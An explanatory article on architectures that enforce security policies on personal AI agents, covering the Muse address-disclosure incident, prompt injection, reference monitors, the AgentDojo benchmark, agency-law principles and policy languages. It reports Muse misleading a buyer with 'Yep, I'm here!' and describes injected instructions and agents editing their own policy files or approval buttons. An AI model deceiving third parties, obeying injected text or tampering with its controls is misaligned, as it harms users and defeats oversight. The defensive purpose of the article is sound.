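# Architectures that enforce security policies on personal AI agents

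## What is a personal AI agent, and what does it mean to enforce a policy on one?

A personal AI agent, or personal agent, is an AI system that uses tools and accounts to carry out tasks for one user, often without supervision of each step. It may read the user's mail and files, browse the web, buy things and send messages in the user's name. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, both launched in 2026, are consumer products of this kind. A policy specifies which actions and data flows are allowed, which are forbidden, and which need someone's approval first. Enforcing a policy means placing a component between the agent and the outside world to stop forbidden actions, even when the agent's AI model has made a mistake or been manipulated.

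### The keyboard sale

Meta announced Muse, a personal AI agent, on 8 September 2026. It runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Later that month, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle a Facebook Marketplace listing for a computer keyboard. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that within a day Muse had accepted an offer, given the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Robb was out and unaware of the visit, but Muse messaged the buyer from his account: "Yep, I'm here!" Robb describes the price as a lowball one in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026). He learned of the deal only when Muse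 told him afterwards, and he then instructed it not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him.

David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, gave Meta's first public reply. He said that Meta was looking into the case, and that in similar reports it had consistently found Muse following direct instructions and asking for permission correctly (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*). After the review, he said Meta had found "no breach of privacy controls" (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*).

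Robb's later account fits that finding. He told Grantham-Philips that the disclosure came from an "always allow" permission he had granted when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile. He had also put his pickup address in a template for Muse's replies to buyers. He had assumed that, whatever the setting, Muse would check with him before giving out the address or accepting an offer.

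It is still unclear what the permission screen showed him. Most people would consider answering messages, accepting a price and inviting a stranger to their home to be three different permissions, but a single "always allow" may have covered them all without any indication that it did. Robb says Meta intends to make the prompt clearer, which suggests the company thinks users could misunderstand it. An agent can do something its user did not intend even when there has been no breach.

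In a smaller mishap in the same trial, Muse seemingly suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set for a different item, and Meta acknowledged a pricing error. Ordinary code could have caught this if it had received the price as a number in a separate field. If the offer was a sentence in a chat message, the code would first have had to find the number in the text. In the case of the address, as far as anyone has reported, there was no recorded limit for code to check.

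### How an agent works

A chatbot answers and waits. An agent runs the same sort of language model in a loop, and the loop goes roughly like this:

1. The user makes a request, such as to sell a keyboard for no less than a certain price.
2. The agent's software assembles one long text from the provider's standing instructions, a description of every tool the agent has, the user's request and a record of what has happened so far.
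3. The model takes in this text and generates a continuation, which is either a reply to the user or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request for an outside action: the name of a tool, such as "send message", with a value for each of its fields, such as the recipient and the wording.
4. The software carries out the tool call, using whatever passwords or access tokens the user has entrusted to the agent.
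5. The software adds the result, for instance the buyer's answer, to the text and returns to step 2. The loop ends when the model generates a final reply or the software reaches a set limit.

The model only produces text, and nothing happens in the world until the software acts on a tool call in step 4 of the loop. That step is therefore the natural place for an enforcement point, a component outside the model that every action must pass through and that can allow the action, block it or refer it to the user.

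The other, less convenient feature is that whatever comes back in step 5 joins the same text as the request in step 1. A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words), which can include the user's orders, the provider's rules and a stranger's message. Developers put special markers between these parts and train their models to give the user's words more weight than the words on a web page. This helps, but the markers' effect also comes from training, and nothing in the model guarantees that it will never treat a sentence in an email as if it came from the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed systems for user permissions, states that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data".

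Databases had a similar weakness. A website that pasted a visitor's input into a database command could run a command that the visitor had typed. Programmers dealt with this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equally firm separation, and it is hard to see what a complete one would look like, because an agent is useful only if it reacts to what it reads. For example, if a buyer asks to come on Thursday instead, that should change what the agent does next.

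Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that the model mistakes for instructions. The text can be in an email, a calendar invitation, a product review or a shared file. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's accounts, only a way to put the text where the agent will read it. The keyboard buyer got the address from Muse by asking for it, and there is no evidence that he used prompt injection.

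### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company where many customers shared one computer. Customers could run a compiler that had permission to write files in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write there.

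Every component worked as designed. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's request, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each name a file and grant the right to use it. If customers must supply a capability for the output file, a customer without one for the billing records cannot trick the compiler into writing to them.

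A personal agent is in the same position as the compiler, but has much more authority. A stranger who cannot log in to a user's mailbox can still send email to it. If the model follows instructions in that email, the mail service receives a valid request from the user's own account and has no reason to refuse it. Many services also reset passwords by email, so an agent with full access to a mailbox can often get into many of the user's other accounts. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, who compares using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list", with the risk depending on which keys.

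The standard answer is to give the agent less access. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for secure systems, including least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage a mistake can do, whether the cause is an attack, a bug or a misunderstanding, but it doesn't make mistakes less likely. For example, an agent selling a keyboard needs to read and answer messages about that one listing. It doesn't need the seller's address until the seller has chosen a buyer, so a stricter design would have kept the address out of the reply template and released it only then.

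Limits on an agent's access to data should be in place before the agent can read it. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto points out in Grantham-Philips' report that an agent with access to a credit card account can take in the whole transaction history within seconds. The user can withdraw the access later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen.

Least privilege is harder to apply to a personal agent than to a compiler. A compiler does one job, so its makers can list the files it needs. Users give a personal agent its job in a sentence or two, the job changes through the day, and what the agent needs may become clear only halfway through. Needs also differ between users. Michael and Roesner give the example of a product-wide rule that lets an agent send passport details only to the websites of recognised airlines. The rule obstructs a user who books through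 a specialist travel service, and it doesn't protect a user who never wants the details sent anywhere.

### Training a model and enforcing a rule

A developer can get an agent to respect a limit in two broad ways. One is to train the model so that it tends to ask before sharing an address and to ignore orders that arrive in an email. The other is to enforce the limit from outside the model, with software that inspects each tool call and blocks those that break the policy.

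Training covers situations that nobody wrote a rule for, and it can take account of tone and context, which simple code cannot. But it only makes a model likely to follow a policy and doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose a model resists 99 out of 100 injection attempts. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who made a hundred of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and the attacker chooses how many to make. Real attempts are not independent, and a capable attacker does better than chance by varying what works. Nobody can inspect the model's weights to see where the rule stops applying, and the next version of the model may behave differently.

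Deterministic enforcement means checking actions with ordinary code, which gives the same verdict for the same input without using a language model. If the code refuses every payment above $50 to a new recipient, no wording in an email can change that verdict, even if the email has misled the model. But the code has no judgement, so it blocks only what the policy describes and allows everything else, including harmful actions that no one foresaw.

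Many designs put a second language model between the agent and its tools to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead. This reviewer is outside the agent and handles rules in everyday language better than code does. But because it is also a language model, text that misled the agent may mislead it too if it sees that text. Michael and Roesner note that AI guardrails, their term for checks of this type, are vulnerable to attacks that adapt to them, while deterministic systems need very precise policies. Twelve of the 21 proposals they survey rely on deterministic enforcement, in which they include systems that ask the user to decide.

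### The reference monitor

James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force in 1972, specified what makes an enforcement point trustworthy. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to assume that some of them would attack it from within. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against what the program's user is allowed to do. The mechanism that does the checking must run on every attempt, be impossible to tamper with, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

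A personal agent can easily fail the requirement of constant invocation, because it usually has several routes to the same result. A rule on the "send email" tool achieves little if the agent can also send email through a browser where the user is logged in to webmail, or by writing and running its own program. The enforcement point has to cover every route, or the design has to close the uncovered ones.

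Tampering does not require malice. If the policy is in a file that the agent can edit, the model may edit it as a step towards finishing a task. If approval is a click on a screen that the agent controls, the agent can make the click itself. Both the policy and the approval button therefore have to be outside the agent's control.

Model reviewers have the most difficulty meeting the requirement to be small. A person can read a few hundred lines of code and test every branch, but nobody can do that with a model of many billions of parameters. The deterministic proposals don't yet meet Anderson's standard either. Michael and Roesner found none whose enforcement has been proven correct. Two of the systems, *f*-secure and FORGE, come with formal analyses of their architecture, but their developers have not verified the code.

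The three requirements don't cover what the policy contains. If Robb's recorded permission for Marketplace replies was "always allow," even a reference monitor that met all three would have let the message with his address go out.

### What can go wrong, and who causes it

Designers have to decide what they are defending against before they can say whether a defence works. Security researchers call this a threat model. Michael and Roesner sorted the proposals in their survey by the source of trouble each one assumes, and the four sources they found look like this for a personal agent:

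| Source of trouble | Example | Proposals that assume it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile content | A web page or email contains an injected instruction | 2 |
| Hostile tools | A third-party add-on passes on the data it receives | 6 |
| An erring agent | The model misses a price limit, or follows injected text | 10 |
| The provider | The company that runs the agent misuses its access | 1 |

A proposal can appear in more than one row. Six of the 21 specify no threat model, which makes their security claims hard to assess. The count of two for hostile content understates how many proposals address it, because the ten that assume an erring agent also cover an agent misled by hostile content. Twelve proposals aim to prevent unauthorised actions in general, while three aim only to keep private data from leaking.

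The assumed adversary determines where the enforcement point can go. If the adversary is hostile content, the enforcement point can run on the provider's servers next to the agent. If it is a hostile tool, the enforcement point must also restrict what data the tool receives, because checking whether the agent may call the tool does not control what the tool does with the data afterwards. If it is the provider, a check on the provider's own servers gives little protection, since the provider can change or remove it. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so its users have to trust Meta for any check that runs there. Only one proposal treats the provider as an adversary, probably more because the case is difficult than because it is unlikely.

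Of the four rows, Robb's pricing mishap belongs in the one for the erring agent, but the disclosure of his address fits none of them well. According to Meta, no one attacked the agent and it stayed within its permission, and the fault was that the permission didn't match what the user took it to mean.

### Measuring resistance to prompt injection

Most claims about defences against hostile content rest on benchmarks. A widely used one is AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs introduced in 2024. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with mail, calendar and files, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank account. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill that has arrived as a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the wrong account. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same setting gives 629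 security cases. In each case, the agent comes across the attacker's text in the results of its tool calls while it works on the user's task. Ordinary code then checks the final state of the simulated accounts, so no language model has to judge the outcome.

AgentDojo reports three measures:

- Task success is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Task success under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task correctly without harmful side effects.
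- Attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

Each of these measures can be misleading without the others. An agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero, even though it completes no tasks. An agent that halts at the first suspicious sentence also blocks most attacks, but anyone who can email the user can stop its work, and only task success under attack measures this weakness.

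Scores from different models are not directly comparable, because the attack success rate depends on both how often injected text deceives the model and how often the deceived model completes the attacker's task. If one model follows the injected text in 30% of cases but fails to complete half of those attacks, its attack success rate is 15%. A second model that follows the text in 20% of cases and completes every attack has a rate of 20%, which is a worse score even though the model is deceived less often. Debenedetti and colleagues found that weaker models often looked safer because they could not complete the attacker's task. The wording of the attacks also matters, since a text that works on one model may have little effect on another, and a newer model may have been trained on the published attacks. A fair test of a defence therefore runs the same model against the same attacks with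 and without the defence, and reports how much all three measures change.

If an agent withstood all 629 attacks and the cases were independent, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. The cases reuse the same 27 goals, so they are not independent and the real uncertainty is larger. The figure also applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark, and an attacker who knows the defence will write different ones.

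## Which principles are personal agents expected to follow?

No user would want an agent to carry out the attacker goals in AgentDojo. Robb's case is harder to judge, because Muse apparently stayed within its permission. Deciding whether it still acted wrongly requires an account of what an agent owes the person it works for. Lawyers developed such an account for human agents over centuries, and standards bodies, AI companies and privacy scholars have since written their own. These accounts overlap enough to combine into ten principles, but they differ on when an agent may refuse its user and what it owes to everyone else.

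### Agency law

Agency law covers relationships in which one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal) and under the principal's control, as a lawyer does for a client. The standard American summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (American Law Institute, 2006). *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines what several of the *Restatement*'s duties would each mean for an AI system.

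Obedience means following the principal's lawful instructions and staying within the authority the principal has granted. Instructions often leave a lot unspecified. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, without saying which platform to use, which customers to approach or how to sell to them. The *Restatement* requires the agent to fill such gaps by reasonably inferring what the principal wants and, in some circumstances, by asking. An agent can therefore exceed its authority even if it follows every instruction literally. It also normally may not delegate the work to a subagent unless it reasonably believes the principal consents, or an emergency arises when the principal can't be reached.

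Disclosure means making a reasonable effort to tell the principal whatever they would want or need to know, including the agent's own breaches of duty. This is hard to apply to a language model because researchers can't yet reliably determine what a model "knows" or whether it reports that accurately.

Loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. The agent may not take a personal profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side in a deal or compete with the principal. It also may not use the principal's property for its own purposes or a third party's, and the duty of confidentiality applies the same rule to the principal's confidential information. Kolt finds only limited evidence that current AI agents pursue interests of their own, but for-profit companies build the most advanced ones. An agent could use what it learns about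 its user to produce personalised marketing, or to train new models that the user never asked for.

The *Restatement* also imposes a duty of care, which requires the competence and diligence that agents in similar circumstances normally show. NYU Law names care and loyalty as the two fiduciary duties, which are duties owed by someone whom another person has to trust. Care may matter more for software than for people. Kolt argues that human agents mostly go wrong through bad motives, whereas AI agents often fail because a task is beyond their competence. Muse's pricing error looks like a failure of care, since nobody has suggested that Meta gained from it.

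None of these duties binds an AI agent directly, because under the *Restatement* a computer program cannot be a legal agent and is only an instrument of the person using it. Kolt therefore uses agency law to analyse the problem and doesn't argue that courts already apply it. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes three models for what the provider itself owes the user. The provider can accept a fiduciary's duties, take on limited duties under a specific contract, or supply the agent as a tool and leave all the risk with the user. Some current terms of service follow the third model.

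Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The June draft included a duty of loyalty to the user and restrictions on making money from the user's data, according to a summary by Warner's office (2026).

### Web standards

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has long used "user agent" as its technical term for browsers and similar software. *The Fiduciary Duties of User Agents*, by Robin Berjon, a technologist who co-edited the W3C's privacy principles, takes the word "agent" literally. It argues that a browser should put its user's interests ahead of its maker's, much as a lawyer has to recommend settling a case when that is better for the client, even if a trial would bring in more fees. The writer Cory Doctorow recounts the argument in *The disenshittified internet starts with loyal "user agents"*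 (Pluralistic, 2024). Berjon also considers making the duty a legal one, partly because regulators have enforced the EU's data protection law weakly.

W3C's *Privacy Principles* (2025) assigns user agents four duties:

- Protection goes beyond encryption. The software must limit how long it keeps data, help ensure that others collect only what is strictly necessary, and require guarantees from those who receive it.
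- Discretion means taking care over how it discloses personal data. This is different from secrecy, because software can share some data and still deserve the user's trust.
- Honesty means giving users relevant information when they can take it in. A long legal notice doesn't satisfy this duty, and neither does a one-line summary in a consent box.
- Loyalty means siding with the user in all situations, including against the software's maker. Processing that benefits the maker at the user's expense is disloyal even if it happens alongside processing that helps the user.

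W3C's newer *User Agents*, published on 22 October 2026, covers AI systems that take automated actions for a user. It reduces the list to protection, honesty and loyalty, with limits on revealing data now part of protection. Its version of honesty suits personal agents better. If the software acts in ways the user can't readily observe, it has to show which sources it used, what it did and what the result was.

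In one of the note's examples, a website asks for several permissions at once, and the user must be able to see the full set and grant only some of them. A Marketplace permission built on that rule would have let Robb allow replies to buyers in the keyboard sale while withholding his address. The note has less standing than the 2025 statement, which W3C and its members endorsed after a long process of consensus-building. One W3C group produced the note, and it has no such endorsement.

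### Company principles

*An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025), written by Google security engineers, sets out three principles. First, an agent must have well-defined human controllers, so the system around it has to distinguish their instructions from everything else the agent reads and get their approval for critical actions. Second, the agent's powers must have limits that suit its purpose, and it must not be able to expand those powers itself. Third, its actions and planning must be observable, which requires secure logs of its inputs and tool calls.

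*Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (Anthropic, 2025) lists five principles: human control, transparency, alignment with what people value and expect, privacy, and security. Human control includes being able to stop or redirect the agent and approving high-stakes steps before it takes them. For example, an agent that finds a company is overspending on software should ask before it cancels any subscriptions. Alignment covers misread instructions. A user who asks an agent to organise some files probably doesn't want it to delete apparent duplicates, even though the request doesn't forbid it.

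Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and task completion. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to let a task fail rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

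These documents apply to different parts of an agent. Google's principles are mostly requirements for the software around the model, whereas Microsoft's code describes how the model should behave. Anthropic's framework includes both kinds of principle. The difference affects what users can check, because they can inspect a log or a permission setting but not a model's willingness to accept shutdown.

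### A data store the user controls

Schneier (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, starts from the data an agent would need. A good assistant would have to know more about its user than an email provider or a phone does, and the security technologist thinks no current AI system is close to deserving that access. He proposes keeping personal data in a separate store, so that security specialists can improve its protection without waiting for AI developers. It would have to meet six requirements:

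1. It can take in all kinds of personal data, including messages, transactions and what other systems have inferred about the user.
2. Different AI models can draw on it, so the user isn't tied to one provider.
3. It can prove that data is accurate, for instance to a bank considering a loan.
4. The user decides who sees which parts and when, can withdraw access quickly, and can look up who has had it.
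5. It is secure against people who try to read the data and people who try to change it.
6. It is easy to use without security training.

The third and fifth requirements introduce integrity, which in security means that data is correct and free from unauthorised changes. Agency law and the W3C duties barely cover it, but a personal agent depends on it heavily. If an attacker can alter the record of whom the user trusts or where bills should go, the agent may do serious harm while obeying every instruction. Schneier discloses an interest in the proposal, since he works on this kind of technology at the company Inrupt.

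A separate store also cannot control what an agent does with data once the agent has it. The store can control which items the agent receives, but a user who wants help with a loan has to release income data to the agent.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum proposed one such principle in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), before personal agents existed. Her theory defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, rather than as secrecy or control over every use. Patients tell doctors things they wouldn't tell an employer, and they expect the doctor to share some of that information with a specialist. W3C draws on the theory in its 2025 statement, noting that people expect different privacy at work, in a café and at home.

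Five parameters describe a flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). Suppose a user is having chemotherapy, and her agent has read the treatment dates in her calendar. The agent has to book a dental appointment and move a meeting at work.

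| Parameter | Booking the dentist | Moving the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user's agent | The user's agent |
| Recipient | Her dentist | Her manager |
| Subject | The user | The user |
| Type of information | Dates of chemotherapy | Dates of chemotherapy |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | As an excuse, without her agreement |

The dentist needs the chemotherapy dates because treatment affects when dental work is safe, but the manager needs to know only that the user is unavailable on Thursday. A rule that blocked the dates everywhere as "sensitive" would interfere with the dental booking, while a rule that allowed them for making appointments would also allow the agent to include them in its message to the manager. If the user had asked the agent to explain her absence to her manager, the transmission principle would be different and the same message would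 be acceptable.

Robb's address shows that whether it is appropriate to share information can depend on the transmission principle alone. Sellers routinely give their address to a buyer who is coming to collect something. The recipient, subject and type of information would have been the same if Robb had chosen the buyer himself and been at home to meet him.

Contextual integrity doesn't supply the norms, and people may dispute them. Nissenbaum favors established norms by default but allows that a new practice can be better. Personal agents may have no established norms to follow. Few people, for example, have settled views on whether an agent may tell a friend's agent that its user is free on Saturday. Researchers have nonetheless built systems that check an agent's messages against the theory's five parameters.

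### The ten principles

The table merges these demands into a working list. Where the sources word much the same demand differently, the definition follows the version that best fits a personal agent.

| Principle | Definition | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised action | The agent does only what the user has asked for or allowed, read as the user would reasonably mean it. | Kolt (obedience); Google; Anthropic |
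| Least privilege | The agent has only the access that its current task needs. | Saltzer and Schroeder; Google |
| Instructions only from the user | Within the provider's standing rules, only the user can give the agent orders, and anything else it reads is just information. | Google; Anthropic |
| Confidentiality | The agent passes on personal data only where that fits the norms under which people shared it. | Kolt; W3C (discretion); Nissenbaum; Schneier |
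| Consent | The agent asks the user before any step that is serious, hard to undo or outside what the user has agreed to. | Google; Anthropic; W3C |
| Interruptibility | The user can stop the agent or withdraw its authority at any time, and the agent does not resist. | Microsoft; Anthropic; Kolt (revocation) |
| Accountability | The agent's actions leave a record that the user can check and that shows who authorised what. | Google; Schneier; Kolt |
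| Honesty | The agent gives the user a true and usable account of what it is doing, and does not deceive the people it deals with. | Kolt (disclosure); W3C |
| Care | The agent works with the competence and diligence that people would expect of a human doing the same job. | *Restatement*; NYU Law |
| Loyalty | The agent puts the user's interests ahead of those of its provider and of anyone else. | Kolt; W3C; Senator Mark Warner's office |

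Merging the principles loses some detail. W3C's duty of protection is split among least privilege, confidentiality and care. Schneier's concern with integrity comes under care, since a careful agent wouldn't act on a record that anyone could have altered. The principles can also conflict. An agent that asks for consent at every step is so slow that the user may stop reading the questions, and a detailed log kept for accountability creates more private data to protect.

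The model contract for agents from Loyal Agents, a project at Stanford University, separates two kinds of term that the table mixes: duties, such as loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure, and authorisations, such as spending limits and approved vendors. The duties govern how the agent acts within its authorisations, so an agent that stays within its spending limit can still be disloyal if it picks the vendor that pays the agent's provider a commission.

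### Overruling the user

Suppose a user tells an agent to transfer most of her savings to someone she met online last month. Obeying her may conflict with protecting her interests, and the sources differ on which should take priority.

According to W3C's 2025 statement, a user agent may sometimes have to protect people from themselves, by slowing them down or by preventing a dangerous decision altogether. For instance, it should stop a person from consenting to permanent monitoring. The 2026 note has no such passage, although it still allows a browser to block a page that attacks its visitors.

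Doctorow accepts the warning and the delay but insists that users must be able to override them. Browsers refuse to open a site whose security certificate has expired, which is usually right, but the visitor may be the site's owner and know that the certificate merely needs renewing. He acknowledges that security specialists object that a fraudster can talk a victim through any override the victim can use, so only an absolute ban prevents this. He replies that bans and checks also do harm. Beyond a certain point, a bank's anti-fraud questions mostly obstruct honest customers, who rarely face them, while fraudsters practise answering them every day. A company that can overrule its users will also be tempted to do so for its own benefit. He recalls that Facebook used legal threats to shut down a tool that automatically unfollowed every account for its users, and said it was protecting those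 users.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, takes a position between these two. An AI adviser with fiduciary duties should refuse egregious requests, such as illegal or highly unethical acts, and otherwise warn the user and respect the decision. For example, someone who asks about vaping should get the information along with the risks. Erickson leaves the exact line open, but it may depend on how severe and how likely the harm is, whether it is immediate or builds up over years, and whether it falls on other people.

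The practical differences between these positions are fairly small. All of them allow an agent to object, explain and slow things down. They differ on whether there are any lawful acts an agent should keep refusing however often the user insists. The best candidates are acts that are both irreversible and typical of fraud, such as transferring savings. Even if the agent refuses, the user can still log in to the bank and make the transfer by hand.

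### Providers and other people

W3C's loyalty duty requires an agent to put its user ahead of the company that built it, but none of Google's three principles or Anthropic's five headings does. W3C's 2026 note lets a provider take payment, including from someone other than the user, as long as the payment doesn't change whom the software serves. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that companies may steer agents towards their own interests, and that no rule currently requires them to disclose such conflicts. It proposes a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers of consumer agents, particularly in areas like finance and healthcare. Kolt leaves open whether companies that invest heavily in agents can expect the agents to partly serve their commercial interests in return.

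The conflict can also arise without advertising. In one of Kolt's examples, a company's agents act for both the buyer and the seller in the same negotiation. Each user expects the best price, and the company can't give it to both. Meta was already in a related position in the keyboard sale, since it ran both the seller's agent and the marketplace.

W3C and Kolt disagree about how agents should treat third parties. Under W3C's 2026 note, a user agent serves its user first whenever interests conflict. Kolt thinks "single-minded loyalty" is the wrong aim for AI agents, because an agent that is perfectly loyal to one user may still harm others. For example, it could run the user's online shop at a profit by charging some customers unfairly high prices or buying goods whose production badly damages the environment. Agency law partly addresses this, because agents have a duty to obey only lawful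 instructions, but much of what harms other people is legal. If agents are to consider other people's interests too, somebody has to decide whose values the agent serves and how much weight they get against the user's. A provider that made this decision alone would gain a ready excuse for overruling its users.

W3C defines honesty as a duty to the user, while agency law also expects an agent to be honest with the people it deals with. Muse told the buyer "Yep, I'm here!" when nobody was there to meet him. Telling Robb everything straight away would have satisfied W3C's definition, but Muse would still have misled the buyer.

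The agent also reads information about the user's friends, colleagues and relatives, none of whom agreed to let an agent read it. W3C describes an older form of this problem, in which someone uploads an address book to a website and reveals the contact details of people who would have objected. Loyalty to the user doesn't protect these people, because using a friend's secret might well be in the user's interest. Contextual integrity does protect them, because its norms also cover information about people other than the user. If a friend writes in confidence that she is about to lose her job, the norms of that conversation still apply when the agent decides whether to mention it to a landlord who has asked for a reference.

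## How does a written principle become a rule that software can check?

Software can't check whether an agent is loyal, so someone has to turn the principle of loyalty into tests that a few lines of code can perform, such as whether an email's recipient is in the user's address book. Even if the principle sounds complete in English, that person still has to decide which tool calls it covers, which facts determine whether a call complies, and what the software does when a call doesn't.

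### From a requirement to a control

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a procedure for making these decisions. It is written for organisations that apply management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 to AI agents. Those standards describe responsibilities and risk processes but contain nothing a program could run. The procedure rewrites each requirement as a control with seven parts, κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩. The table shows these parts for the rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders.

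| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Actor: the person, agent or sub-agent that acts | The procurement agent |
| x | Action | Create a purchase order |
| r | Resource or outside effect that the rule protects | The vendor record |
| φ | Condition | The vendor is on the approved list |
| δ | Decision: allow, deny, escalate to a person, only log, or rewrite the action | Allow or deny |
| ε | Evidence that the control leaves behind | A signed record of the decision |
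| o | Owner: whoever answers for the control | The procurement department |

The next step is to judge whether software can enforce the control at run time, just before the action takes effect. Koch's rubric has six criteria, and a control is a good candidate if:

- discovering the harm afterwards would be too late
- software can observe everything the rule depends on before the action
- the rule is precise enough to give a definite answer
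- applying it takes little social or ethical judgement
- a mistake would be hard to undo
- the log will show clearly what the control did and who was responsible.

Requirements that do badly on these criteria belong elsewhere, such as in the system's design or a later audit. Ambiguous cases with a large impact go to a person by default.

Koch applies this to an imaginary company's procurement agent, which compares quotes and drafts purchase orders. The approved-vendor rule and a rule that a person must approve purchases above €5,000 both score high, because the vendor and the price are fields in the tool call. Restricting the agent to the systems it needs scores high to medium, and much of that work happens in advance, when someone decides which credentials to give it. Making every change traceable and replayable scores medium to high, because the software must log changes as they happen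 but people review the log later. The requirement that supplier rankings be fair, explainable and open to challenge scores low, and Koch leaves it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

By the same criteria, Robb's new instruction to Muse, not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him, should be enforced at run time, because the harm is immediate and hard to undo. This is difficult if Muse agrees to a pickup in an ordinary chat message, because code would have to recognise the agreement in free text, as with his price limit. If Marketplace gave agents a separate "confirm pickup" tool, with the time and place as fields, the rule would take one line of code. Whether a principle can be enforced therefore depends partly on how developers have designed the tools.

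Koch proposes the method but has not tested it on a working agent. The scores also depend on judgement, and two reviewers could easily disagree about which systems an agent "needs".

Researchers have tried three ways to turn what a user wants into a rule that software can check. The user can write plain English that a model compiles into a rule, an expert can write the rule in a policy language, or a model can derive new rules for each task.

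### English that a model compiles

Provos (2026), in *IronCurtain*, describes a prototype personal assistant whose user writes a "constitution" in ordinary English. Language models turn it into fixed rules, which ordinary code then applies to every tool call. According to the IronCurtain website, the translation has four stages:

1. A compiler model translates the English into rules for each tool, using a library of ready-made checks that the developers have already verified.
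2. A scenario generator invents test cases meant to expose gaps and contradictions.
3. A verifier compares the compiled rules with the original intent.
4. A judge revises the policy repeatedly until it fits the spirit of the constitution as well as it can.

Provos gives an example for git, the program that software developers use to track versions of their files. The constitution lets the agent do anything in git that stays on the user's machine, and requires it to ask before all other git operations. The compiler produced three rules. The first allows five commands that only read, such as viewing the history. The second allows five that change local files or records. The third requires the user's approval for four commands that contact other computers. The compiler reduced "all other operations" to these four commands, although git has many more than the fourteen that the rules cover. The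 system's default determines what happens to the rest, so the default is also part of the policy.

Provos assumes that the model will at some point be confused or deceived, so he gives it no direct access to anything valuable. In the basic mode, the agent acts by writing short programs that run in a sandbox with no access to files or the network. These programs can only call functions such as "send email". A trusted process outside the sandbox turns each function call into a tool call, checks it against the compiled rules, and allows it, denies it or refers it to the user. Each call has named fields, so a rule can refer to an email's recipient, which would be much harder if the agent produced raw web traffic. The software that carries out the approved calls runs in further sandboxes.

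Some agents, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, need a full command line. IronCurtain runs these in a container, a sealed environment with its own files and no network connection. The container can communicate only with the trusted process and with a proxy that forwards requests to the agent's language model. These requests require a secret key, but the container holds only a fake one in the right format, which the proxy replaces with the real key. The user's passwords and access tokens also stay outside the container, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't make it reveal any of these credentials.

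When the trusted process denies a call, it returns the relevant part of the constitution as the reason, which may also help the model get back to its task. Users can turn on a model reviewer that approves some of the calls they would otherwise decide themselves. The reviewer receives only the user's words and a cleaned-up description of the action. It can approve sending the user's work to a server if the user wrote "Push my changes to origin", but not if they only wrote "go ahead".

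IronCurtain is a research prototype. At its release it handled files, git, web pages and web search, so the email policies in its documentation were illustrations. Provos gives no figures for how often the compiled rules match what the user meant.

### Rules that an expert writes

Someone who knows a policy language can skip the translation. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for this purpose. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and what to do if they hold. The following rule makes an agent ask before it transfers money to anyone outside the family (the exclamation mark means "not"):

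```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

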